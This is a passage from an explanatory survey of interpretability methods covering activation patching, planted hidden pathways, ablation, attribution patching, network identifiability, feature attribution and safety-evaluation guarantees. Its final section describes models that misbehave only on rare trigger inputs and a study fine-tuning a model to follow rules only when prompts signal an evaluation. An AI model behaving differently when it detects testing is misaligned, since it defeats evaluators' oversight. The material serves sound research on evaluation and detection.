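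For example, in the three-unit network that Grant and colleagues built, the first edit produced the answer "class A" only through unit 3, which is normally inactive. Holding that unit at 0 reduces the edit's score from 0.5 to 0 and returns the answer to "class B", so the test correctly flags this edit. The second edit works through unit 1 at a value that also occurs in a natural class A state, so its score stays at 0.25 and the test correctly does not flag it.

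The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions in the four language models. "Visible in single units" covers the first three types of pathway, which drive at least some neurons outside their natural ranges. For the last column, the researchers moved the later activations towards nearby natural ones before limiting each neuron.

| Task and pathway | Distance at the edited site | Limiting each neuron | Also moving towards natural states |
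|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, visible in single units | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gender, within natural ranges | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Verb agreement, visible in single units | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Verb agreement, within natural ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

The high scores for visible pathways partly follow from the design of the test. When the planted units are new and normally silent, limiting them to their natural range means holding them at 0, which is nearly the same as switching off the pathway. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a sanity check. The scores also vary with the setup. One GPT-2 configuration's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76 on a different graphics card.

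Pathways in which each neuron stays within its natural range are the harder and more informative case. Limiting neurons individually can't expose an unusual combination of ordinary values. Moving the whole activation pattern towards natural ones helped in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but no method was reliably better than chance on the gender task in Qwen.

### How often DAS used the planted pathways

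Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with visible pathways. In 81% to 100% of its successful interventions on the gender task, those pathways contributed more than half of the margin. We could then learn almost nothing from high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) about how the model normally chooses a pronoun.

The share was lower for verb agreement, at 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low figures in GPT-2 to its strong natural signal for grammatical number. DAS also relied less often on the pathways that are hardest to detect. On the gender task, pathways within natural ranges dominated 6% to 25% of its successes.

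The problem also appeared when the researchers trained DAS on the original models, added the pathways afterwards, and multiplied the size of the patch by up to four. Visible pathways then dominated 31% to 77% of the successes on the gender task. Large edits can evidently activate hidden pathways even when no search has targeted them.

The problem got worse when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the original model and the 32 directions in which activations varied most. On the gender task with visible pathways, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and the pathways dominated 76% to 100% of those successes. A researcher who didn't know this might have taken the successes as evidence of a second, independent representation of gender.

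These percentages don't measure how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary research, because Liu and Chen chose how many pathways to plant and made them strong. Exceeding the natural range by one standard deviation typically shifted the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3. The experiments show that DAS will use a hidden pathway when one is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism, but not whether training creates such pathways.

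### The search for wrong mechanisms in unmodified models

Liu and Chen applied their test to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspect if activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical preference for the answer. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods were suspect. Restricting the search didn't raise the rate in these models. DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B when the search excluded only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction, and none of those successes were suspect.

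Qwen was the exception. Standard interventions, averaged over all sites, produced no suspect successes, but in restricted searches on verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes were suspect with one component barred and 47 of 155 with four barred. On the gender task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 were suspect. All of these suspect successes came from edits at the last token that pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers can compensate for the limits the test imposes.

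The low rates for standard methods are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the test flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible in single units, but at most 2.6% when unit values stayed within their natural ranges. Even at a 2.6% detection rate, flagging 0.8% of successes would be compatible with almost a third of all successes depending on unusual combinations of ordinary values. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss pathways that run through attention heads or other positions.

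The results also do not settle the original dispute. Liu and Chen found few suspect cases, but they edited the residual stream, where both sides would expect few. Makelov and colleagues found their misleading directions inside an MLP and recommended the residual stream as the safer place to search.

### Choosing a safer replacement value

Using only values that occur naturally, as resample ablation does, can reduce the risk. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 to test interpretability hypotheses, also resamples activations to keep its tests close to natural runs. But resampled values, like patched ones, can still form unnatural combinations.

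*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the network treat the input as a different one or by creating a contradiction that did not occur in training. A measure of how much a component matters should count only deletion.

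The proposed remedy is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(output with the component set to a, original output)]

The constant used in optimal ablation carries no information about the current input, so any additional damage from another total ablation must come from spoofing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, finds this constant by starting from the mean and running up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. In GPT-2's name task, optimal ablation of the median component did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

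Networks C and D show what optimal ablation can miss. In C, which averages h1 and h2, the best constant for h1 is 0, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Resampling h1 doubles the error to 0.5. In D, which outputs the larger of the two, setting h1 to −1 causes no error, because the output then equals h2, which is correct on both inputs. Optimal ablation therefore gives h1 no importance, even though patching it can change the output. The method measures how well the network could do without a component, not whether the component normally has an effect. The constant also doesn't have to be a value the component would normally take, since −100 would work as well as −1 in D.

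Another remedy is to move the edited state back towards natural ones. Luo and colleagues (2026) use a generative model trained on activations to do this for steering. Liu and Chen note that this checks the state only where the researcher edited it, and their results suggest that being close to natural states there is weak evidence of a genuine mechanism.

Adding a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers while DAS was learning its direction worked better. On GPT-2's gender task, the share of successes dominated by visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty can steer a search towards the natural mechanism only if the search is able to find it. In restricted searches, the pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes.

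### Interactions between components

Even a patch that activates no hidden pathway can give a misleading measure of a component's importance. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of patching the same component: restoring its clean value in a run on a corrupted input, and putting its corrupted value into a run on the clean input. The second effect equals the first plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network.

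In the table, +1 is the clean input and −1 the corrupted one, and network E outputs the smaller of h1 and h2.

| Network | Output | Gain from restoring h1 | Loss from corrupting h1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Average of h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Larger of h1 and h2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| E | Smaller of h1 and h2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

Here, a negative interaction indicates that the units can replace each other, and a positive one indicates that they depend on each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the change of input has little effect on the component or the rest of the network, and zero when the later layers respond linearly. Vig and colleagues used very similar prompts, which explains why they found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect.

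The two measures can rank components very differently. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.996 for verb agreement, where the prompts differed in a single word. It was 0.51 for the name task when the corrupted prompt contained three different names, and 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium.

Subtracting the interaction doesn't solve the problem. Restoring one of the heads that copy the right name had the largest effect of any head, 2.58, but corrupting it had an effect of only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. Ranking heads by restoration would correct that mistake, but it would also drop eight of the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name, because restoring one of them does little when the rest of the run contains no repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information about how components work together.

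Interactions between groups of heads can be larger still. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced the preference for the right name by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit. The other 118 heads helped while the circuit was intact but pushed towards the wrong name once it was ablated, a change that scores for single heads couldn't have predicted.

### Errors from estimating patches with gradients

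The gradient estimates that save researchers from patching every component are known as attribution patching. If a patch changes an activation by δ, and g is the gradient of the output score M with respect to that activation, the estimate is g·δ. The leading error is

½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. Suppose M = a² and the patch raises a from 1 to 3. The true change is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, and the correction supplies the missing 4.

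Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of this error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. Earlier fixes used the curvature of the patched component, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the component's. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, which is 1 in the example above. In Pythia-410M, flagging scores over 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

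Error was measured on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. For the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the average error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting it into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. In Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a single correction, one step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. Error remained high on factual questions, at 57% in Gemma-2-9B after five steps, compared with 61% for the plain gradient estimate.

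*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components usually account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. The method therefore patches a few well-chosen components exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the estimates for the rest.

Cruder substitutes for patching can fail completely. A reward model's score is the exact sum of its components' direct contributions, so one can read these off without editing anything. In two reward models, Nadaf found average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03 between these contributions and the effects of patching. Patching also captures a component's effects through later layers, which its direct contribution omits. The gradient corrections would bring estimates closer to the effect of an exact patch, but if the exact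 patch works through a hidden pathway, a perfect estimate of its effect will be just as misleading as the patch.

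## What can changing only the input reveal about the inside?

Patching and ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Changing the input is an intervention that avoids this risk and requires no access to the internals. It reveals nothing about the hidden units of networks A to D, because all four output x for any number x, not just −1 and +1. For many other networks, though, the outputs determine almost everything about the weights.

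### How hidden units show up in the output

A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces. For example, ReLU(3x − 6) stays at 0 until x = 2 and then rises, so a unit that computes this function normally leaves a kink in the network's output at x = 2. With two inputs, the kinks from a first-layer unit lie along a straight line, and that line gives the ratios between the unit's weights and its constant.

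Units in later layers leave lines that bend. Suppose a second-layer unit switches on when

½ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1

rises above 0. Where x is negative, the first term is 0, so the unit switches on at y = 1. Where x is between 0 and 2, it switches on at y = 1 − ½x. The line of kinks therefore bends at x = 0, where the first-layer unit ReLU(x) switches on. The bend shows that ReLU(x) comes earlier in the network, and the slope after it shows that its weight is half that of ReLU(y).

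In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that the kinks in a ReLU network's output determine the number of layers and units and the weights of every hidden layer, apart from the order of the units and the scale of each. The proof has two main conditions: the output's slope must change wherever a unit switches on or off, and the kinks of any two connected units must cross somewhere. Even then, it excludes a negligible set of networks. In tests on small networks, they recovered weights very accurately, but sometimes could not identify a small fraction of those in the second layer.

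The second condition can fail, for example, when a later unit is always off while an earlier one is on. The connection between them then never affects the output, so no query can measure its weight. A researcher who can edit activations could measure it by taking an input where the later unit is on, setting the earlier unit to a positive value, and observing the change in the later one.

### Different activations behind the same function

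The ambiguity of scale already appears with a single unit:

2·ReLU(3x − 6) = 6·ReLU(x − 2)

The networks 2·ReLU(3x − 6) and 6·ReLU(x − 2) both output 0 up to x = 2 and 6x − 12 after that. At x = 3 both output 6, but the hidden unit's activation is 3 in the first and 1 in the second. The first network's smaller outgoing weight offsets its larger incoming weight and bias. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged. Outputs alone can therefore identify a ReLU network only up to rescaling and reordering. This hardly matters for a claim about which units feed into which, but a steering strength chosen for one of these two networks would be wrong by a factor of three in the other.

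An older theorem covers networks of any depth whose units compute the S-shaped function tanh(x/2). Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that if two such networks satisfy certain conditions and give the same output on every input, they have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering and changes of sign. The signs are ambiguous because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so reversing all of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, along with its constant, changes nothing. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, give the conditions:

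- No weight or constant is zero.
- The constants within a layer all have different absolute values.
- If two units in a layer receive input from the same earlier unit, the ratio of their two weights is not a fraction with a small denominator. The cut-off for "small" depends on the size of the layer.

Almost any randomly chosen weights satisfy the theorem's conditions. The proof extends the network's input to complex numbers, where tanh(x/2) becomes infinite at odd multiples of πi. For a network with a single input t, a first-layer unit tanh((wt + b)/2) becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, and their spacing gives the size of w. The infinite points of second-layer units crowd around each of these, those of third-layer units crowd around the second-layer points, and so on, so counting the levels of crowding gives the number of layers. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the output, so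 the theorem establishes identifiability but doesn't provide a practical method.

The conditions exclude redundant units. If two units have the same incoming weights and constant, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. In networks A, B and C, for example, the two outgoing weights add up to 1.

ReLU networks have further ambiguities. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two networks with three hidden units each:

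- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

When both inputs are 0, all three hidden units are off in the first network and on in the second, yet both networks output −6. They agree on every other input too, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u and the remaining terms cancel. So no one could tell from the outputs which units respond to an input. But Ramakrishnan proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can remove this ambiguity, so that rescaling and reordering the hidden units are the only changes that preserve the outputs.

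Even the number of layers can be ambiguous, as in an example from Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both sides rise from 0 to 1 as x does and are flat elsewhere, but the left side needs two hidden layers and the right side only one. Zhang and Bölcskei characterise all such coincidences for inputs between 0 and 1. Apart from degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function exactly when one network can be derived from the other in finitely many steps, using the axioms of a logic with truth values between 0 and 1.

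It isn't clear how often these extra ambiguities arise in practice. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weights that are identifiable up to rescaling and reordering. But it also constructs a region where the weights are not identifiable, even though no unit is superfluous. Both regions have positive volume, so neither is negligible, and the theorems don't show which kind of weights training tends to produce.

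### How many inputs are enough

The uniqueness theorems assume that the researcher knows the output on every possible input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite number of inputs can be enough when the architecture is known. For very smooth activation functions such as tanh, the outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the whole function, where q is the number of weights and constants in the network.

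For ReLU networks, no finite number is enough. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, describe a function with a small bump, for example

ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 2.01) − ReLU(2x − 4.01)

The network's output is 0 everywhere except between 2 and 2.01, where it rises to 0.005. Unless a query falls in that interval, the network looks like one that always outputs 0. For any finite set of queries, a narrow enough bump can fit between them.

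Recording activations greatly reduces the number of inputs needed to determine the weights. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights and a suitable activation function such as tanh, the number of inputs only has to exceed the width of the widest layer. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 20,301 weights and constants. The theorem for outputs alone requires 40,603 inputs for this network, while the one for recorded activations requires 101. The researcher undoes the activation function and solves a set of linear equations for each layer. Recording each unit directly also fixes the units' order and sign.

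This is a surprisingly strong result in favour of observation, because someone who has worked out the weights from recordings can compute the effect of any edit without making one. It doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the researcher already knows the form of the mechanism and lacks only the weights. But the result doesn't cover every network or every set of inputs. If two units always agree, as in networks A to D, the equations for the next layer have many solutions. Natural inputs may also be less varied than the result requires.

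### Random examples and chosen inputs

Even when data determine a function, finding it may take too long. Chen and colleagues study networks of the form

F(x) = s₁ReLU(w₁·x − b₁) + … + sₖReLU(wₖ·x − bₖ)

Each sᵢ is +1 or −1, no weight vector wᵢ is longer than R, and no bᵢ exceeds B. The algorithm chooses its own inputs and, with high probability, finds a network whose mean squared error is at most ε, averaged over inputs whose d entries are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, R, B and 1/ε, so neither grows exponentially with the size of the network.

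Nobody knew of such an algorithm for random examples, where the learner cannot choose the inputs. Chen and colleagues cite several results suggesting that none exists. Some apply only to restricted kinds of algorithm, and others assume that certain problems are hard on average. Enough random examples would also determine the function, so the obstacle is the computation needed to find it. A learner who chooses inputs can move along a line and watch the slope change as a single unit switches on, but when inputs have many entries, random points almost never lie close enough together for this.

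*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) has since narrowed the gap with an efficient method for sums in which every unit has a positive coefficient. It is still an open question whether an efficient method exists for general coefficients under bell-curve inputs, even without the constants bᵢ.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm finds a network that behaves like the original but may have different weights. The bump shows why it can't guarantee the same ones. Recovering the weights requires further assumptions, and most such results cover simple networks. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) recovers the weights of a class of deeper networks with polynomial activation functions. For a fixed depth, the number of queries is polynomial, but the exponent in the bound grows with the square of the depth. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) provides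 guarantees for attention and reports finding no earlier ones based on queries alone.

### Deleting part of an input

Most researchers who perturb inputs want to know which features of the input, such as pixels, words or an applicant's income, the output depends on. This is a more modest aim than recovering weights. Feature attribution methods give each feature a score for how much the output depends on it.

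The obvious test is to remove an input feature and see whether the output changes. As with ablation, something has to replace it. A photograph with a grey square in it, or a sentence with a missing word, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the feature mattered. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues (2021) add that a model's response to such inputs partly reflects accidents such as its random starting weights. Readers of an explanation, however, expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

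Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining as a remedy. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), tests an attribution method by replacing the pixels it ranks highest in each training and test image, then training a new network on the altered training images. Because this network was trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy indicates that the missing pixels carried useful information.

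The drawback is that retraining produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain. Suppose a hospital prints its name in two corners of every X-ray, and a network diagnoses patients by reading the left one. A good attribution method would rank the left corner highest. If the researcher removes that corner from the images and retrains, the new network can read the right corner just as well. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the method appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. ROAR may not be fully reliable for that either, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is.

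Hase and colleagues instead include inputs with missing features in the original model's training from the start, so the model they test is the one people will use. This is a better solution where it is possible, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

### Which correlations a test should break

Janzing and colleagues (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that unnatural combinations of features are not a defect of these tests, because a model's inputs are numbers that somebody enters. Typing a different income into a loan model doesn't change the credit score in the next field, so a causal test should change the income without changing the credit score, even if the two are usually correlated.

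Consider a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, both features are always equal, and they are −1 or +1 equally often. The Shapley value, a popular attribution score borrowed from game theory, reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all orders. On the input (1, 1), the result depends on how one treats the features not yet revealed:

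| Treatment of the hidden feature | Expected output after revealing only x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer it from the revealed one | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Draw it from its usual distribution regardless | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first treatment gives half the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, because it treats observing that x₂ is 1 as equivalent to setting x₂ to 1. Observing and setting are on different rungs of Pearl's ladder, so Janzing and colleagues recommend the second treatment.

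They seem right if the question is what the model's formula uses. The same argument supports patches that make h1 and h2 disagree, and it has the same drawback. A model that outputs x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)² also outputs x₁ on every natural input, since x₁ = x₂ on those inputs, but changing x₂ from 1 to −1 on the input (1, 1) raises its output from 1 to 5. The model depends on x₂ only for inputs that don't occur in the data, so the dependence may not matter to someone who wants to know how the model treats real applicants.

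An applicant might also ask what would happen if they earned more. A higher income might raise their credit score too, so the answer depends on how the features influence each other in the world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that measuring feature importance requires causal context.

### When one score is not enough

Even if everyone agreed on how to replace missing features, a single score per feature could leave out what the user wants to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, which is based on Shapley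 values, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope on the way from a baseline to the input, are both complete and linear.

With one feature and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score at x = 1 to be f(1) − f(0). Compare two models:

- The first outputs x.
- The second outputs 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x after that.

Both models' outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 1, so both get a score of 1. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a loan applicant who took the positive score as advice to increase x would be right only about the first model.

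The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user sees only a feature's scores and must decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to that feature near the current input. For any rule the user follows, the guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses sum to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the region of interest and that the class of models contains the necessary piecewise linear functions, as it does for reasonably large ReLU networks.

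This is a worst case over all such models, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Simpler methods based on the model's local behaviour, such as its gradient, did better on simple tables of data. On images, every method was close to guessing, though each feature was a single pixel, which may have very little effect on its own.

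The failure comes from the summary, not from changing the input. In the example, one more query at x = 1.1 would show that the first model's output rises and the second's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally good models rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, as two networks would if each read a different corner of the X-ray. A complete ranking has to order the pair, and a faithful one has to match the order each model uses, so the ranking can't be the same for both models, as stability requires. Someone studying one network can give up stability, because its ranking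 doesn't have to hold for another network trained on the same data.

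## Which guarantees have been proved for each kind of access?

Safety evaluators usually see only a model's inputs and outputs, and a model that misbehaves on rare inputs can pass every test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a lower bound on how far off the evaluators' estimate of the model's risk can be.

### Testing without access to the internals

Call the inputs that set off the bad behaviour triggers. A random test input is a trigger with a probability of at most ε, and a random input from real users is one with a probability of at least δ. Score each output for harm from 0 to 1, and let L be the difference between the average score on triggers and on other inputs. The model's risk is its average score in deployment. Now compare this model with a safe one that behaves identically except on triggers. After m random tests, any method of estimating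 the risk has an expected error, on at least one of the two models, of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.5, L is 1 and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11.

Srivastava's bound follows from a short argument, which also doubles it. The 1,000 tests miss every trigger with probability 0.905. When they do, the two models produce the same outputs, so the evaluator must report the same risk for both. Their true risks differ by 0.5, so the two errors add up to at least 0.5 and average at least 0.25. Multiplying by 0.905 gives an expected error of at least 0.226.

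Here, an evaluator would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of including a trigger. Even after finding one, the evaluator wouldn't know how often users will supply it.

An evaluator who chooses each input based on earlier outputs might do better. For such an evaluator, Srivastava scatters the triggers among the inputs by an unpredictable rule and proves a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers, that is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. It is so small because random scattering makes triggers as rare in deployment as in testing, which leaves very little risk to misjudge. The small bound doesn't show that adaptive testing works. Suppose the trigger is a random 20-digit password that half the users type. If each query can test one password, 1,000 queries find it with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁷, however the evaluator chooses them,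 and the risk is again 0.5.

A model that can recognise tests makes the problem worse. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows that when a model's behaviour may depend on signs of evaluation, passing a finite set of tests establishes only that the model belongs to an equivalence class, a set of models the tests cannot tell apart. That set can include both models that behave well everywhere and models that behave well only when they detect a test. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow its rules whenever a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. It complied perfectly when the signal was present but behaved differently when prompts conveyed the same intent without the explicit signal.

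If a trigger never occurs during testing, ε is 0 in the formula for random tests, and the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests the evaluator runs. The remedy is to change the tests or the access, since a model can't react to a difference between testing and deployment if there isn't one. Santos-Grueiro also grants that behavioural tests can find concrete failures and measure how well a model complies under the tested conditions.

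### A probe and some deployment data

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a "white-box" evaluator, who has a probe that detects triggers. Let γ be the share of triggers the probe catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the risk to within t, except with probability η, from

(18/(γ²t²)) ln(12/η)

samples of deployment data and equally many of test data. For a probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, with t and η both 0.05, that is about 48,700 of each.

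The evaluator in this result only reads a probe, which is observation, so the result doesn't show that intervening is better than observing. It also doesn't isolate the value of seeing the internals, because Srivastava's definition lets this evaluator sample deployment data, which the black-box evaluators can't do. Someone with deployment data and no access to the internals could get the same precision by running the model on about 738 samples and averaging the scores of its outputs.

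The theorem also appears to be wrong for imperfect probes. Suppose triggers make up 10% of inputs in both testing and deployment, the harm score is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs. The true risk is 0.10, but with unlimited data Srivastava's estimate approaches about 0.012. This happens because the proof wrongly cancels two denominators when it corrects the average scores for the probe's mistakes.

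### What a sample of interventions guarantees

The figure of 738 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, and it applies equally to edits. Suppose a researcher ablates one attention head and measures on each prompt how much the answer changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the researcher draws n prompts independently, the probability that the sample average differs from the true average by more than t is at most

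2e^(−2nt²)

Setting both t and this probability to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/0.005, or about 738. This n doesn't depend on the size of the network. If the effect can range from −1 to 1, n rises to 2,952.

This guarantee covers only the average effect of one edit on one population of prompts. An edit that does nothing on 97% of prompts and completely changes the answer on the other 3% has an average effect of 0.03, the same as an edit that changes every answer by 0.03. Even if none of the 738 trials shows an effect, the edit could still matter on about 0.4% of prompts.

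The guarantee also doesn't extend to other edits. There are 4,096 ways to ablate some subset of 12 neurons. To be 95% confident that every estimated effect is within 0.05 of its true value, a researcher needs 2,402 prompts, only about three times as many as for one edit. But each prompt requires 4,096 runs, and 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Anyone who tries many edits and reports the one with the largest effect needs the same correction for the number of edits tried.

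### Predicting edits that nobody has tried

Researchers need an assumption about the mechanism to draw conclusions about untested edits. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. Their procedure finds an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, performs it on the real system, and discards every candidate whose prediction was wrong. It repeats this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention up to a chosen size. If the original set included the true model, that model is never discarded, so the shared predictions are correct even for interventions nobody performed.

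If the candidates are networks A to D and patching h1 reverses the output on both inputs, only network A, which outputs h1, fits the results. The researcher can then predict the effect of setting h1 to any other value. But if the real network outputs h1 cubed, it passes the same two tests, and setting h1 to 2 produces 8 instead of the predicted 2. The procedure doesn't reveal this mistake, because the real network wasn't among the candidates.

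Observation alone can't provide such a certificate when the candidates fit every recording but predict different results for interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that for any learner, there is a candidate on which its expected share of wrong predictions is at least half the largest share on which any two candidates differ. As in the argument for black-box tests, the learner has the same evidence whichever of the two candidates is correct, so it must give the same answer. This bound quantifies the gap that the causal hierarchy theorem describes in general terms.

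Each image in the experiments showed three handwritten digits, and the first digit determined which of the other two decided the answer. In the ordinary images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could rely on either shape or colour. Standard image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new ones, but their answers differed from the shape rule on 26% of edits to a single digit.

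Khanzadeh and colleagues then applied their procedure to 18 networks built to have one identifiable unit per digit. Certifying what a network responded to in one image took an average of 13.6 edits, each recolouring or swapping a digit. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, the network's output matched the certified prediction to within 0.05 on every permitted edit.

In three of the networks, the first digit could also affect the output by a second route, which bypassed the unit that all the candidates relied on. When the researchers allowed edits to that unit and used the larger of their size limits, 97% of the runs on these networks ended with a false certificate. Every candidate predicted the same effect from setting the unit, so the procedure did not test that intervention, which in fact had no effect. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. In general,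 if the surviving candidates are wrong about 5% of the permitted interventions, about 60 random ones are enough to reveal this with 95% probability. Language models add a difficulty, because their variables don't come with labelled units and a researcher must first choose an alignment map.

### Proofs from the weights

The weights determine the output on every input, so someone who has them can sometimes prove facts about inputs that nobody has run. One example is the function with a narrow bump between 2 and 2.01, which any finite number of queries could miss. Its formula shows that it consists of straight pieces that meet only at 2, 2.005 and 2.01 and is flat outside that range, so checking those three points proves that the output never exceeds 0.005.

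A larger network has too many such pieces to check one by one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In these models, the attention head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

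There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. A shorter proof checks only sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Because of how attention mixes its inputs, if the model is right on the sequences of this kind that are relevant to a given input, it must also be right on that input. Even shorter proofs replace some parts of the computation with their worst case.

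| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about some parts | About 2 million | 70.2% |

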